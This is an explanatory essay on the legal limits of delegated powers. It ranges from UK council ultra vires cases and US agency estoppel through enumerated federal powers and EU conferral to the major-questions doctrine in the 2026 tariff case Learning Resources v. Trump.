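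The bank lost before both the first judge and the Court of Appeal in *Credit Suisse v Allerdale Borough Council*, but on different grounds. According to The Independent's *Law Report*, Mr Justice Colman thought that a council could sometimes set up a company and guarantee its loans, but that Allerdale had done so for improper reasons. The Court of Appeal held that the council had no such power, and that the guarantee was therefore "a legal nullity". The bank had paid its money to the company, so the council had nothing to give back.

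It is hard to feel very sorry for Allerdale's council, which set out to get around a limit it knew about. It is easier to sympathize with the bank, although a lender of £6 million, unlike the supplier of a few tons of coke, can afford a lawyer to read the statutes.

### Parliament widens the grant

These decisions made banks nervous about lending for any council project with an arguable legal basis, at a time when the government wanted private money to pay for public buildings. Parliament responded with the Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997, which lets a council certify that it has the power to make a long-term contract for services. The contractor can then rely on the contract even if the council was wrong. Local taxpayers and auditors can still challenge it. If the court sets the contract aside, the contractor gets whatever compensation the parties agreed in advance, or damages as if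 the council had broken a valid contract. This protection is narrower than that given to people who deal with companies, because it depends on a certificate and covers only some contracts. It would not have covered Hammersmith's swaps, because the banks were not supplying services.

Parliament tried to widen councils' powers through section 2 of the Local Government Act 2000, which let a council do anything it considered likely to improve the economic, social or environmental wellbeing of its area. Ministers wanted councils to treat this as a "power of first resort", and the first half-dozen cases supported that approach, according to Local Government Lawyer.

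Ten London councils, including Brent, tried to save money on insurance by setting up a mutual company, London Authorities Mutual Limited, that would insure its members without an outside insurer's profit. They expected to cut their premiums by 15 to 20 per cent. Each member put in capital and promised to pay more on demand. Risk Management Partners, a commercial insurer that wanted the business, argued that Brent had no power to take part.

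Brent replied that it could spend the savings on its residents' wellbeing, but the Court of Appeal rejected this in 2009. As Bates summarizes the court's reasoning in *Update: local government*, the power was broad, but promoting wellbeing required substantive action, and saving money did not by itself improve anybody's life. Lord Justice Moore-Bick, quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *The political dimension*, accepted that a council might be able to cut its costs under section 2 if it had identified a purpose for the money that would improve wellbeing. Lord Justice Pill thought it unlikely that Parliament had given councils "carte blanche", and was troubled by the guarantees and the element of speculation. Section 111 did not authorize the scheme either, because setting up an insurance company went well beyond buying insurance, which might be incidental to running schools and roads.

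The court's concern about risk had some basis, since each council had promised to cover losses of uncertain size. But Parliament had used about the widest words available, and the judges still read them in light of cases like *Hazell*, much as earlier judges had read "all other business" in a power of attorney. Within days, the council's side called for a change in the law, as Shifrin (2009) reported in *Councils call for law change after Laml verdict*, and later that year Parliament passed a provision specifically on mutual insurance. The councils also won an appeal in the UK Supreme Court's *Brent London Borough Council and others v Risk Management Partners Limited* (2011), but that appeal covered only whether they should have put the insurance out to tender, not the ruling on their powers.

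Section 1 of the Localism Act 2011 went further by giving English councils the power to do anything that individuals generally may do, even if no public body has ever done it before. A council does not need to show any benefit to itself, its area or its residents. So a council, unlike most delegates, now only has to check that nothing forbids what it wants to do.

Section 1 still has limits. A council cannot use it to impose a tax, because individuals have no power to tax, as Dorset Council's *General power of competence* points out. Dobson writes in the Law Society Gazette that restrictions on a council's older powers still apply where those powers overlap with the new one, and that a council acting for a commercial purpose must do so through a company. Fulham could now wash its residents' clothes, but it would need a company to run a laundry as a business. It is less certain whether a council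 could now enter into swaps, because of the older rules on borrowing.

Parliament had therefore legislated in response to the courts four times in fourteen years. It protected some contractors and widened what councils could do, but it left the ultra vires doctrine in place, so a council that acts outside these wide powers still acts unlawfully.

### Bad advice from American officials

American federal agencies also have only the powers that statutes give them. Some of the hardest cases about those limits involve people who believed what an official told them.

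In the spring of 1945, a farming family in Idaho applied to insure 460 acres of wheat with the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government-owned insurer. They told its local agent that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, where they had previously planted winter wheat. The agent said the whole crop qualified, but a regulation excluded the reseeded wheat. Neither the farmers nor, it seems, the agent knew about the regulation. A drought destroyed most of the crop that July, and the Corporation refused to pay.

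The farmers won in the Idaho courts but lost five to four in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Justice Frankfurter accepted that a private insurer might well have had to pay, but wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent doesn't know it. The government had published the regulation in the Federal Register, its official journal, so the farmers had constructive notice of it, much as the coke supplier had of the gown maker's memorandum. Justice Jackson, dissenting, said that a farmer who tried to keep up with the Federal Register "would never get time to plant any crops".

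An agent's apparent authority can bind a private principal. *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) contains the Supreme Court's fullest explanation of why the government is different. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part time. He would lose the pension if he earned too much, so before taking on overtime he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The office gave him an out-of-date official form and told him the old rule, under which he would lose the pension only if he exceeded the limit two years in a row. Congress had changed the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

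Richmond argued that the government should be estopped, or prevented from going back on a statement he had relied on. Justice Kennedy, for the majority, replied that the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and that Congress had appropriated nothing for people who earned more than the limit. If bad advice could bind the Treasury, officials who disliked a restriction could get around it by telling people it did not apply. Kennedy also expected a flood of claims, and thought the government might respond by giving the public less advice. He pointed out that Congress could help people in Richmond's position through a general law or a private bill for one person, and gave examples of both.

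Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but thought that the constitutional argument had "nothing to do with this case". He wrote that Congress had appropriated money for the pension programme as a whole, and that the dispute was about the rules for running it. Kennedy's worry about officials who deliberately give false advice is serious, but it doesn't fit these facts, where a clerk had used an old form. A court could perhaps have protected only people who relied on honest mistakes. But it would then have had to decide which mistakes were honest, and the majority did not want judges spending public money on that basis. The result is still harsh, because Richmond had done what a careful person would do, and seeking a private bill from Congress takes a lot of effort to recover $3,993.

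### Who may complain?

The farmers and Richmond wanted to hold the government to something that an official had no power to promise. Other people want a court to stop an agency from exceeding its powers, and they need a legal basis for suing, which a statute usually provides. American judges have sometimes heard ultra vires claims without such a statute, but *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025) left little room for them.

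In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The United States has no permanent site for this waste, so the benefit was fairly clear. Texas and Fasken, a local ranching and oil business, argued that no statute allowed the Commission to license private storage away from a nuclear plant. A federal appeals court agreed and cancelled the licence. But under the statute governing such challenges, only a "party" to the Commission's proceedings could sue. Texas had merely sent in comments, and the Commission had refused Fasken's request to join as a party.

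They argued that this did not matter if the Commission had acted entirely outside its powers. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an ultra vires claim is available only when an agency has exceeded its powers and also violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Showing that the agency has probably misread the law is not enough. The claim is also unavailable if a statute already provides adequate court review or rules out other forms of review. He quoted an opinion he had written as an appeals judge in 2009, in which he called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

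Requiring a specific prohibition is hard to reconcile with the principle that a delegate needs permission, not just the absence of a ban. That principle still applies in ordinary challenges under a statute. The Court was worried that people who had missed a deadline, or had no right to sue, would relabel their case as an ultra vires claim to avoid those rules.

In the Texas case, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling that had cancelled the licence, but did not decide whether the Commission had the power to grant it. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reported that two legal experts thought the decision could also make it harder to challenge presidents. In August 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against aid organizations that had brought an ultra vires claim, among others, against President Trump's freeze on foreign aid.

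## Can a government with listed powers do whatever serves the general good?

Parliament could rescue London's travel concessions in a few months because it can pass any law it likes. The US Congress cannot pass any law it likes, because it has only the powers the Constitution delegates to it. The eighteen clauses of Article I, section 8 list its powers, which include collecting taxes, borrowing money, regulating commerce with foreign nations and among the states, setting up post offices and raising armies. The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states or the people any powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the United States nor prohibits to the states. Congress therefore cannot add to its list, whereas a state legislature can ban something because the ban would do good, unless the state or federal constitution forbids it.

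The limits set by a closed list of powers can weaken in two ways. Courts read implied powers into the list, as they do with other grants, and if they read it generously enough, the government can do almost anything. The list also mentions some very broad purposes. Congress may tax to provide for the "general Welfare", and if those words granted a separate power, Congress would hardly need the other clauses.

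### A bank that the Constitution does not mention

Both problems came up in 1791, when Congress passed a bill to create a national bank. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury Secretary, wanted the bank to steady the currency and provide credit. The introduction to a 2021 teaching edition of Jefferson and Hamilton's *Opinions on the Constitutionality of a National Bank* explains that President Washington consulted his cabinet because James Madison, then a congressman, had attacked the bill as unconstitutional.

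Thomas Jefferson, the Secretary of State, thought the bill unconstitutional. In his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank*, he argued that none of the listed powers covered it. The bill laid no tax and borrowed no money, and setting up a bank no more regulated commerce than digging a dollar out of a mine did. He read "general welfare" as the purpose of taxation, not as a separate power. If it were a separate power, he argued, Congress could do whatever was good for the country, and as the only judge of what was good, it would also have "a power to do whatever evil" it pleased.

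That left the clause allowing Congress to make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers. Supporters of the bank argued that it would make taxes easier to collect. Jefferson replied that a means was necessary only if the listed power would be useless without it, and the Treasury could already move money through its own payment orders and the existing banks. If convenience were enough, Congress could claim any power at all, because there was none that "ingenuity may not torture into a convenience". (He was less rigid than this sounds. He ended by advising Washington to defer to Congress if the arguments seemed evenly balanced.)

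Hamilton answered eight days later, in his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank*. He argued that people often call something necessary when they mean only that it is useful. Congress had already passed an act on lighthouses and buoys under its power over trade, although trade can go on without them. He also thought it absurd for a power of Congress to depend on whether state banks happened to exist, since they might close tomorrow.

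Hamilton treated the degree of need for a measure as a question of policy. The legal test was whether the measure had an "obvious relation" to an end within one of the listed powers, and whether any other part of the Constitution forbade it. Under this test, Congress could not create a corporation to supervise the police of Philadelphia, because it had no authority to police the city, but it could create one to help collect taxes. Washington signed the bill two days later.

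The Supreme Court sided with Hamilton in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). After Congress chartered a second bank, Maryland taxed its Baltimore branch, and James McCulloch, who worked there, refused to pay. Maryland's lawyers argued, much as Jefferson had, that "necessary" meant indispensable. Chief Justice Marshall pointed out that another clause lets states tax imports only where "absolutely necessary" for inspecting them, so the framers knew how to write a strict test when they wanted one. He added that everyone agreed Congress's power to establish post offices and post roads let it carry letters and punish people who stole them, even though a post office could exist without either power.

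Under Marshall's test, a law is constitutional if its end is legitimate and within the scope of the Constitution, and if its means are appropriate, "plainly adapted to that end", not prohibited, and consistent with the Constitution's letter and spirit. A law still had to serve a listed end, however useful it was, and Marshall warned that the Court would strike down a law if Congress used its powers as a "pretext" to pursue some other end. He also thought that some powers, such as making war or levying taxes, were too great to be implied as a means to something else. But if a law really served a listed end, Congress alone would decide how necessary it was.

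### Madison's last veto

Two years before *McCulloch*, Madison faced the same problem as President. He had signed the second bank's charter in 1816 because he thought the country's long acceptance of the first bank had settled the constitutional question. The new bank paid the government a bonus of $1.5 million for its charter. John C. Calhoun, a congressman from South Carolina, proposed putting this money and the government's dividends from the bank into a fund for roads and canals.

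The Bonus Bill narrowly passed the House, even after Congress had amended it to give the states more say, according to the Federalist Society's *Madison's Last Veto*. Calhoun had good reason to expect the President's signature, since Madison had been urging Congress to improve the country's roads and canals. Madison had also said that this might require a constitutional amendment, but Calhoun seems not to have taken this as a warning. Two days before Madison's term ended, Calhoun visited him to say goodbye. According to two historians quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *James Madison (1809-1817)*, Madison called Calhoun back as he was leaving and told him, with some embarrassment, that he was going to veto the bill. Henry Clay, the Speaker of the House, begged Madison to leave the bill to his successor, James Monroe, but Madison refused.

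Madison's message of 3 March 1817, which HistoryCentral reproduces as *Veto Message*, argued that the Constitution's list of congressional powers did not include building roads and canals. The power to regulate commerce could not include building its routes without stretching the ordinary meaning of the words. If "general welfare" were a power in itself, the careful list that followed it would be pointless. Madison also argued that this reading would leave courts unable to enforce the boundary between Congress and the states, because whether a law promotes the general welfare is a question of policy that judges cannot decide. Limiting the power to spending would not solve the problem, he thought, because governments do most of their important work by spending money.

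The bill also provided for the states' consent. Madison replied that their consent could extend Congress's powers only in the cases the Constitution specified. Lord Cairns later treated the consent of Ashbury's shareholders in much the same way.

Madison agreed that the roads and canals would do good, writing that Congress might use such a power "with signal advantage to the general prosperity". But he could not find the power in the Constitution, whose lasting success he thought depended on "a definite partition of powers" between the national government and the states. He hoped the country would amend the Constitution to grant Congress this power. The House tried to override his veto but fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed.

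Madison objected to *McCulloch* in a letter of September 1819 to Spencer Roane, a Virginia judge, which Google Arts & Culture reproduces. He argued that everything in a national economy is related, so a power over one thing can become a power over everything. He did not think that Marshall's rule about pretexts would help, and gave the example of a tobacco monopoly. If Congress granted one merely to enrich its owners, the Court could object. But the old French government was said to have granted monopolies to create men rich enough to lend it money. If Congress did the same and called it a means of borrowing, which is a listed power, the Court could not interfere under Marshall's rule.

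The letter also answers the complaint that a strict reading wastes opportunities to do good. If a country has only one government, a power which that government lacks does not exist, but in the United States a power missing from Congress's list may still belong to the states. New York's legislature, for example, had hoped for federal money for the Erie Canal. It authorized the canal six weeks after the veto, and the state paid for it.

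This answer is weaker where no state can do the job alone. Amendment is also much harder than passing an Act of Parliament, since it normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Jefferson himself bought Louisiana in 1803 without waiting for the amendment he thought he needed, and the states never ratified one for roads and canals. In 1936 the Supreme Court accepted Hamilton's view that Congress may spend money on the general welfare even where no other listed power applies, and Congress now pays for many roads.

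### Child labour, wheat and guns near schools

Most arguments about the list since then have concerned the power to regulate commerce among the states. In 1916 Congress banned the interstate shipment of goods from factories that employed children under 14, or made children of 14 and 15 work at night or more than eight hours a day. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, challenged the law. The Supreme Court struck it down five to four in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918).

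Justice Day accepted that Congress could stop interstate traffic in such things as fraudulent lotteries and prostitution, as the ABA Journal's *June 3, 1918* recounts. But he reasoned that cotton cloth was harmless and that the harm to the children was over before anyone shipped it. Day also wrote that the states kept all powers not "expressly" delegated to the national government. The Tenth Amendment does not contain that word, as Marshall had pointed out in *McCulloch*. Justice Holmes, dissenting, could not see why Congress could act against alcohol but not against child labour, on which civilized countries agreed far more.

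The states did have the power to ban child labour, and many used it. But a ban put a state's own mills at a disadvantage, and the state could not keep out cheaper cloth from states that let children work. Congress tried taxing the employers instead, but the Court struck down that law too, in 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, as Madison would have advised. Twenty-eight states ratified it, but 36 were needed at the time.

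Congress returned to the commerce power in 1938 with the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, required extra pay after 44 hours a week, and again restricted child labour. Prosecutors in Georgia charged a lumber manufacturer named Darby with breaking the wage and hour rules. Justice Stone's opinion for a unanimous Court in *U.S. v. Darby* (1941) upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer*. He held that courts could not question Congress's motive for regulating commerce, which left little of Marshall's warning about pretexts. He also held that Congress could regulate work done entirely within one state if it substantially affected commerce between states, and that the Tenth Amendment was no obstacle because it stated only "a truism" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Darby Lumber Company, United States v*).

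A year later, in *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court let Congress penalize an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, even wheat he meant to use on his own farm. Although one farmer's wheat made no difference to the national price, the wheat of all such farmers together did. The Court had come close to adopting as a legal test the idea that had worried Madison, that everything is related to everything else.

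For more than fifty years after *Darby*, the Court found no private activity beyond the commerce power. Then, in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a federal law against carrying guns near schools. The case began when a student in San Antonio brought a revolver to class. The government argued that guns in schools lead to crime and worse education, and that both harm the economy. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for a majority of five, replied that Congress could regulate anything on this reasoning. Striking down the law had little practical effect, since Texas already banned guns in schools. Congress soon passed it again with an added requirement that the gun had moved in or affected interstate commerce, which is true of nearly every gun.

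*United States v. Morrison* (2000) is harder to accept on the merits. Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, said that two football players had raped her, and she sued them under a 1994 law that let victims of gender-motivated violence claim damages in federal court. Congress had gathered extensive evidence that such violence cost the economy billions of dollars and that state courts often treated victims badly. Thirty-six states asked the Court to uphold the provision, but the same five justices struck it down because the violence was not economic activity. Madison's answer that the states can act instead is less convincing here, because state courts were part of the problem.

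The 2010 health insurance law required insurers to accept people who were already ill. This works best if healthy people buy insurance too, so Congress told most Americans to get insurance or pay a penalty. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices agreed that the power to regulate commerce does not let Congress order people to take part in it. Chief Justice Roberts also refused to imply such a power, relying on Marshall's point that some powers are too great to be implied as a means of using other powers. But he joined the other four justices in upholding the payment as a tax. The Court also limited the law's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Congress could offer the states money to expand it, but could not threaten to take away their existing Medicaid funds if they refused.

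### Powers granted by treaty

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only within the powers that its member states have conferred on it in the treaties, and all other powers stay with them. Lawyers call this the principle of conferral. The same article also limits how the Union uses its powers. In areas where it shares power with the member states, it should act only where they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. In every area, it should do no more than the aim requires.

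In 1998 the Union banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The purpose was plainly to reduce smoking, but the treaty did not let the Union harmonize national laws for the sake of health. The Union therefore relied on its power to improve the internal market, arguing that different national rules on advertising hindered trade. Germany challenged the ban, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in 2000. The judges accepted that differing rules could hinder trade in newspapers and magazines, but found that banning advertisements on posters, ashtrays and hotel parasols did not help trade in those products. They added that the Union could consider health when using its internal-market power, provided that the law actually improved the market.

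The Union passed a narrower law in 2003, covering the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany challenged that law too, and lost in 2006. Each country continued to set its own rules for posters and parasols.

International organizations usually have narrower grants. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. It had a good practical reason to ask, because no health service could do much for the victims of even one bomb, so prevention was the only useful treatment. The WHO's constitution set the objective of the highest possible level of health for all peoples and listed the organization's functions, the last of which was to take "all necessary action" to attain that objective.

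In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to three, to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) whether using nuclear weapons would be legal. The judges accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But they reasoned that a bomb injures people in the same way whether or not its use is legal, so the WHO did not need to know about legality to do its work. Under the Court's "principle of speciality", states give each organization powers for particular purposes, and courts will imply further powers only where those purposes require them. The use of force was a matter for the United Nations itself. The judges thought there would be little point in having specialized agencies if an organization could deal with the legality of any weapon that affected its objectives.

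The WHO's supporters also argued that its member states had properly voted for the request. The International Court of Justice replied that a correct vote could not cure an ultra vires resolution. On the same day, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, it agreed by thirteen votes to one to answer a very similar question from the UN General Assembly. The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

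### Who has the last word?

One objection is that listing a government's powers does not limit it, because the people who interpret the list keep reading it more broadly. In 1918 the US Supreme Court held that the commerce clause did not allow Congress to ban the products of child labour from interstate commerce. By 1942 the clause's wording had not changed, but the Court held that it allowed Congress to regulate wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm.

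Defenders of lists reply that a government with listed powers must still justify its laws, even when the list is stretched. History gives them some support. The Union did retreat in its second tobacco law, because its lawyers could not explain how banning cinema advertisements would help trade. Congress hardly retreated in its second law on guns near schools, since it only had to add a phrase. Stephen Weatherill, a scholar of EU law, has argued that the European Court's rulings came to serve as a "drafting guide", from which the Union's lawyers learned what to write in the preamble. A list therefore constrains a government more if judges check whether the justification is true.

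Much also depends on who those judges are. *Hammer*, *Lopez* and *Morrison* were all decided by five votes to four, so one different appointment could have changed the result in any of them. When the Court decided *Darby*, President Roosevelt had appointed five of the eight sitting justices. The Supreme Court is also part of the national government whose powers it judges. But a president can veto a law as unconstitutional even if the Court would uphold it. Andrew Jackson did this in 1832, when he vetoed a bill to renew the second bank's charter, although Marshall had held that the bank was constitutional.

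European courts still disagree about who decides whether the European Union has exceeded its powers. The European Court of Justice claims the final word. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts this in most cases, but reasons that Germany could give the Union only the powers the German constitution allows, and that German judges must be able to check whether the Union has stayed within them.

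The German judges used that claim in May 2020. Since 2015 the European Central Bank had been buying government bonds, about €2.1 trillion of them by late 2019, to push inflation up towards its target of just under 2 per cent. The treaties give the Bank power over monetary policy but leave economic policy mainly to the member states. The European Court had upheld the programme in 2018. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that the Bank had not shown that it had weighed the programme's monetary aim against its economic effects, such as those on savers and house prices. They also held that the European Court had reviewed the programme so loosely that its judgment was ultra vires and did not bind Germany.

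Judges enforcing the limits of a grant of power rarely complain, as these did, that the delegate has not weighed costs and benefits. They worried, much as Madison did about the tobacco monopoly, that if the Bank only had to name a monetary aim, it could make economic policy under that name. But their critics could fairly reply that Article 5 treats proportionality as a limit on how the Union uses a power, not as a test of whether it has one.

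The German court ruled that Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part in the programme unless the Bank showed within three months that it was proportionate. The European Central Bank discussed proportionality at its June meeting and released documents explaining its reasoning. The German parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany over the ruling. It dropped them that December, after the German government promised to do everything in its power to prevent another such ruling. But the government cannot give orders to the Constitutional Court, and the court has not given up its claim to check the Union's powers.

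## How does the major-questions doctrine decide whether a power was granted?

Congress is the delegate in disputes over enumerated powers, but it is the grantor in major-questions cases because it passes the statutes that give powers to the President and federal agencies. It often words these statutes broadly because nobody can foresee every problem. Years later, an official may read those words as granting a power that no member of Congress had in mind, and courts then have to decide whether Congress granted it.

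Under the major-questions doctrine, judges first decide whether an official is claiming an extraordinary power. They consider how much of the economy it affects, how fiercely people disagree about it, whether anyone has claimed it under that statute before, whether it would change the official's role, and whether it falls outside the agency's expertise. If the power is ordinary, they read the statute as they would any other. If it is extraordinary, the official must show "clear congressional authorization", and a plausible reading of the statute is not enough, even if a court would normally accept it.

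The latest full treatment of the major-questions doctrine is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Court held on 20 February that an emergency statute did not let President Trump impose tariffs. The doctrine developed in earlier cases.

### From cigarettes to student loans

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to regulate tobacco. Congress had given it power over drugs, defined as almost any article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine fits that definition fairly well. But the agency had long said that it had no power over tobacco, and the Court did not believe that Congress would have given it power over a whole industry in such cryptic terms.

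The Court reasoned in much the same way in five later cases, and the executive lost all six:

| Case | Words of the statute | What the executive tried to do | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "drugs" | Regulate tobacco products | The tobacco industry |
| *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) | "air pollutant" | Regulate greenhouse gases from small sources, such as shops, schools and churches | Millions of small sources |
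| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Stop landlords evicting tenants during the Covid-19 pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Impose a Covid-19 vaccine mandate through employers | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Move the country's power generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
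| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" | Cancel student loans | $430 billion |

In several of these cases the agency also acted outside its usual field. A public-health agency told landlords whom they could evict, and a workplace-safety agency dealt with a virus that people could catch anywhere. The Court formally adopted the doctrine in *West Virginia*, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on a little-used provision to reshape the electricity industry.

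In these cases, the kind of power an agency claimed mattered as well as its size. On the day the Court blocked the vaccine mandate for workers in general, it upheld one for millions of healthcare workers in *Biden v. Missouri*. Neither statute mentioned vaccines, but the one in *Missouri* let the health department set safety requirements for healthcare facilities. The Court pointed out that states commonly required healthcare workers to be vaccinated and that the department already made them take other precautions. The vaccine rule was a large addition to what the department did, but it was similar in kind to the department's existing rules.

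### Tariffs on every trading partner

The statute in the tariff case was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under it, a President who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat may, among other things, "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He put a 25 per cent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods, then added at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner. The rates changed often, and at one point the tariffs on most Chinese goods totalled 145 per cent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued. The government had collected more than $200 billion from importers by the time it lost the case, according to law professor Ronald Levin's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory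 Review.

Chief Justice Roberts readily found the power extraordinary. On the Government's reading, the President could tax any product from any country at any rate for as long as he liked. The Government also maintained that no court could review his declaration of an emergency, so only a Congress with enough votes to override his veto could stop him. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's almost fifty years, although several had imposed tariffs under other statutes. The Government itself cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and said that the trade agreements resting on them could be worth $15 trillion. Both figures were far larger than the $430 billion at stake in the student-loan plan.

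Setting tariffs is familiar work for a President, which weighed in favor of upholding the tariffs. Justice Gorsuch, who voted against them, agreed with the dissenters on that point but did not think it was enough, because the FDA had lost in *Brown & Williamson* over a power that arguably suited its expertise but that it had never claimed before.

The Government also argued that judges should read emergency statutes generously, since their purpose is to deal with the unforeseen. Roberts had rejected the same argument in the student-loan case. This time he quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, over the hostages that Iran took in 1979. The judges in *Hawtayne v Bourne* also refused to let an emergency enlarge a mine manager's authority.

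The remaining question was whether Congress had clearly granted the power. IEEPA lists nine things a President may do, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. When Congress has let Presidents set tariffs, it has used words like "duty" and added limits. One such statute caps the tariff at 15 per cent and ends it after 150 days. The Government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of shares but not tax it. The Government's reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the phrase it relied on covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing.

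Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the main dissent, found it absurd that a President could ban all Chinese goods under IEEPA, as everyone agreed, but could not charge a one-dollar tariff to let them in. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money. This distinction follows from the Constitution, which grants Congress the power to tax separately from the power to regulate commerce, though it would look odd to an importer, who would much rather pay a dollar than lose the trade. Justice Kagan supported the distinction by noting that IEEPA's nine verbs apply to eleven kinds of transaction, which lets a President take ninety-nine different actions. Apart from the disputed one, regulating imports, none of them raises revenue.

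Kavanaugh's argument from precedent was stronger. In 1976 the Court had unanimously let President Ford charge licence fees on imported oil under a statute that allowed him to "adjust the imports". If a power to adjust imports includes charging for them, it is hard to see why a power to regulate them does not. Roberts replied that the oil statute also let the President do whatever he thought necessary, and that a neighbouring provision mentioned duties. Kavanaugh pointed out that the Court had not relied on either fact in 1976.

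He also relied on President Nixon's 1971 surcharge of 10 per cent on many imports. Nixon's lawyers later defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which contained the same words about regulating importation. A specialist court accepted that defence two years before Congress reused the words in IEEPA. Roberts thought that one cautious decision from a lower court could not settle the phrase's meaning. Nixon had originally relied on other statutes, and his surcharge had lasted less than five months.

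Levin reports in The Regulatory Review that since the ruling, President Trump has reimposed some of the tariffs under other statutes, and that those are also being challenged in court.

### Six votes for the text, three for the doctrine

Roberts wrote for a majority in only part of his opinion. Six justices agreed that the taxing power belongs to Congress and that IEEPA's words do not include tariffs. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in the part that applied the major-questions doctrine.

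| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Position on the doctrine in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applied it against the President |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Declined to use it, because ordinary interpretation was enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Accepted the doctrine, but found clear authorization and would not apply it to foreign affairs |

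So six justices accept the doctrine in some form, and six thought the tariffs unlawful, but only three did both. Max Sarinsky, who co-wrote a brief in the case, notes the irony in *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, that some of the doctrine's firmest supporters voted to uphold the tariffs while the justices who do not accept it voted against them.

The case is therefore a poor test of what the doctrine adds. Levin finds nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that Roberts would have decided any point about IEEPA differently without the doctrine. But the justices explained at length what they think the doctrine is, and they disagree about more than terminology.

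### A rule, or a way of reading?

Gorsuch treats the major-questions doctrine as a clear-statement rule. An official who claims an extraordinary power loses unless Congress clearly granted it, even if the statute's broad words would naturally cover it. He compares Congress to a principal and executive officials to its agents. He writes that courts often read agents' powers strictly because an agent can exploit loose wording in ways that harm the principal. For the same reason, he calls the doctrine "pro-Congress" and rejects the charge that it is hostile to government agencies.

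Congress also has more difficulty than a private principal in taking back power. The owners of a mine can dismiss their manager or cut back his authority whenever they like, but Congress has to pass a law, which the President can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch concludes that once a court has read a doubtful statute in the President's favour, Congress may never recover the power. Amar and Mazzone (2026) find this compelling in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power*. Amar had made the same argument in a brief to the Court, describing presidential power as a "one-way ratchet".

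Kavanaugh replied that Congress can still refuse to fund the President's actions, and that one house can do this alone. Amar and Mazzone answer that this is a clumsy check, because a President can do a lot of damage before the next budget, and shutting down the government is a strange way to object to one policy. Tariffs are a good example, since they bring in money instead of needing it. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad emergency delegations invite abuse but doubts his solution.

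Justice Barrett would give the doctrine a smaller role. She treats it as part of reading a text in context, which for her includes common sense, legal convention and the fact that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress. She thinks a reasonable reader who knows this expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself, and so doubts that it delegated one in vague language. But if the most natural reading still gives the President the power, she would uphold it. "Who are we to get in the way?", she asked, if the Constitution allows Congress to make the grant.

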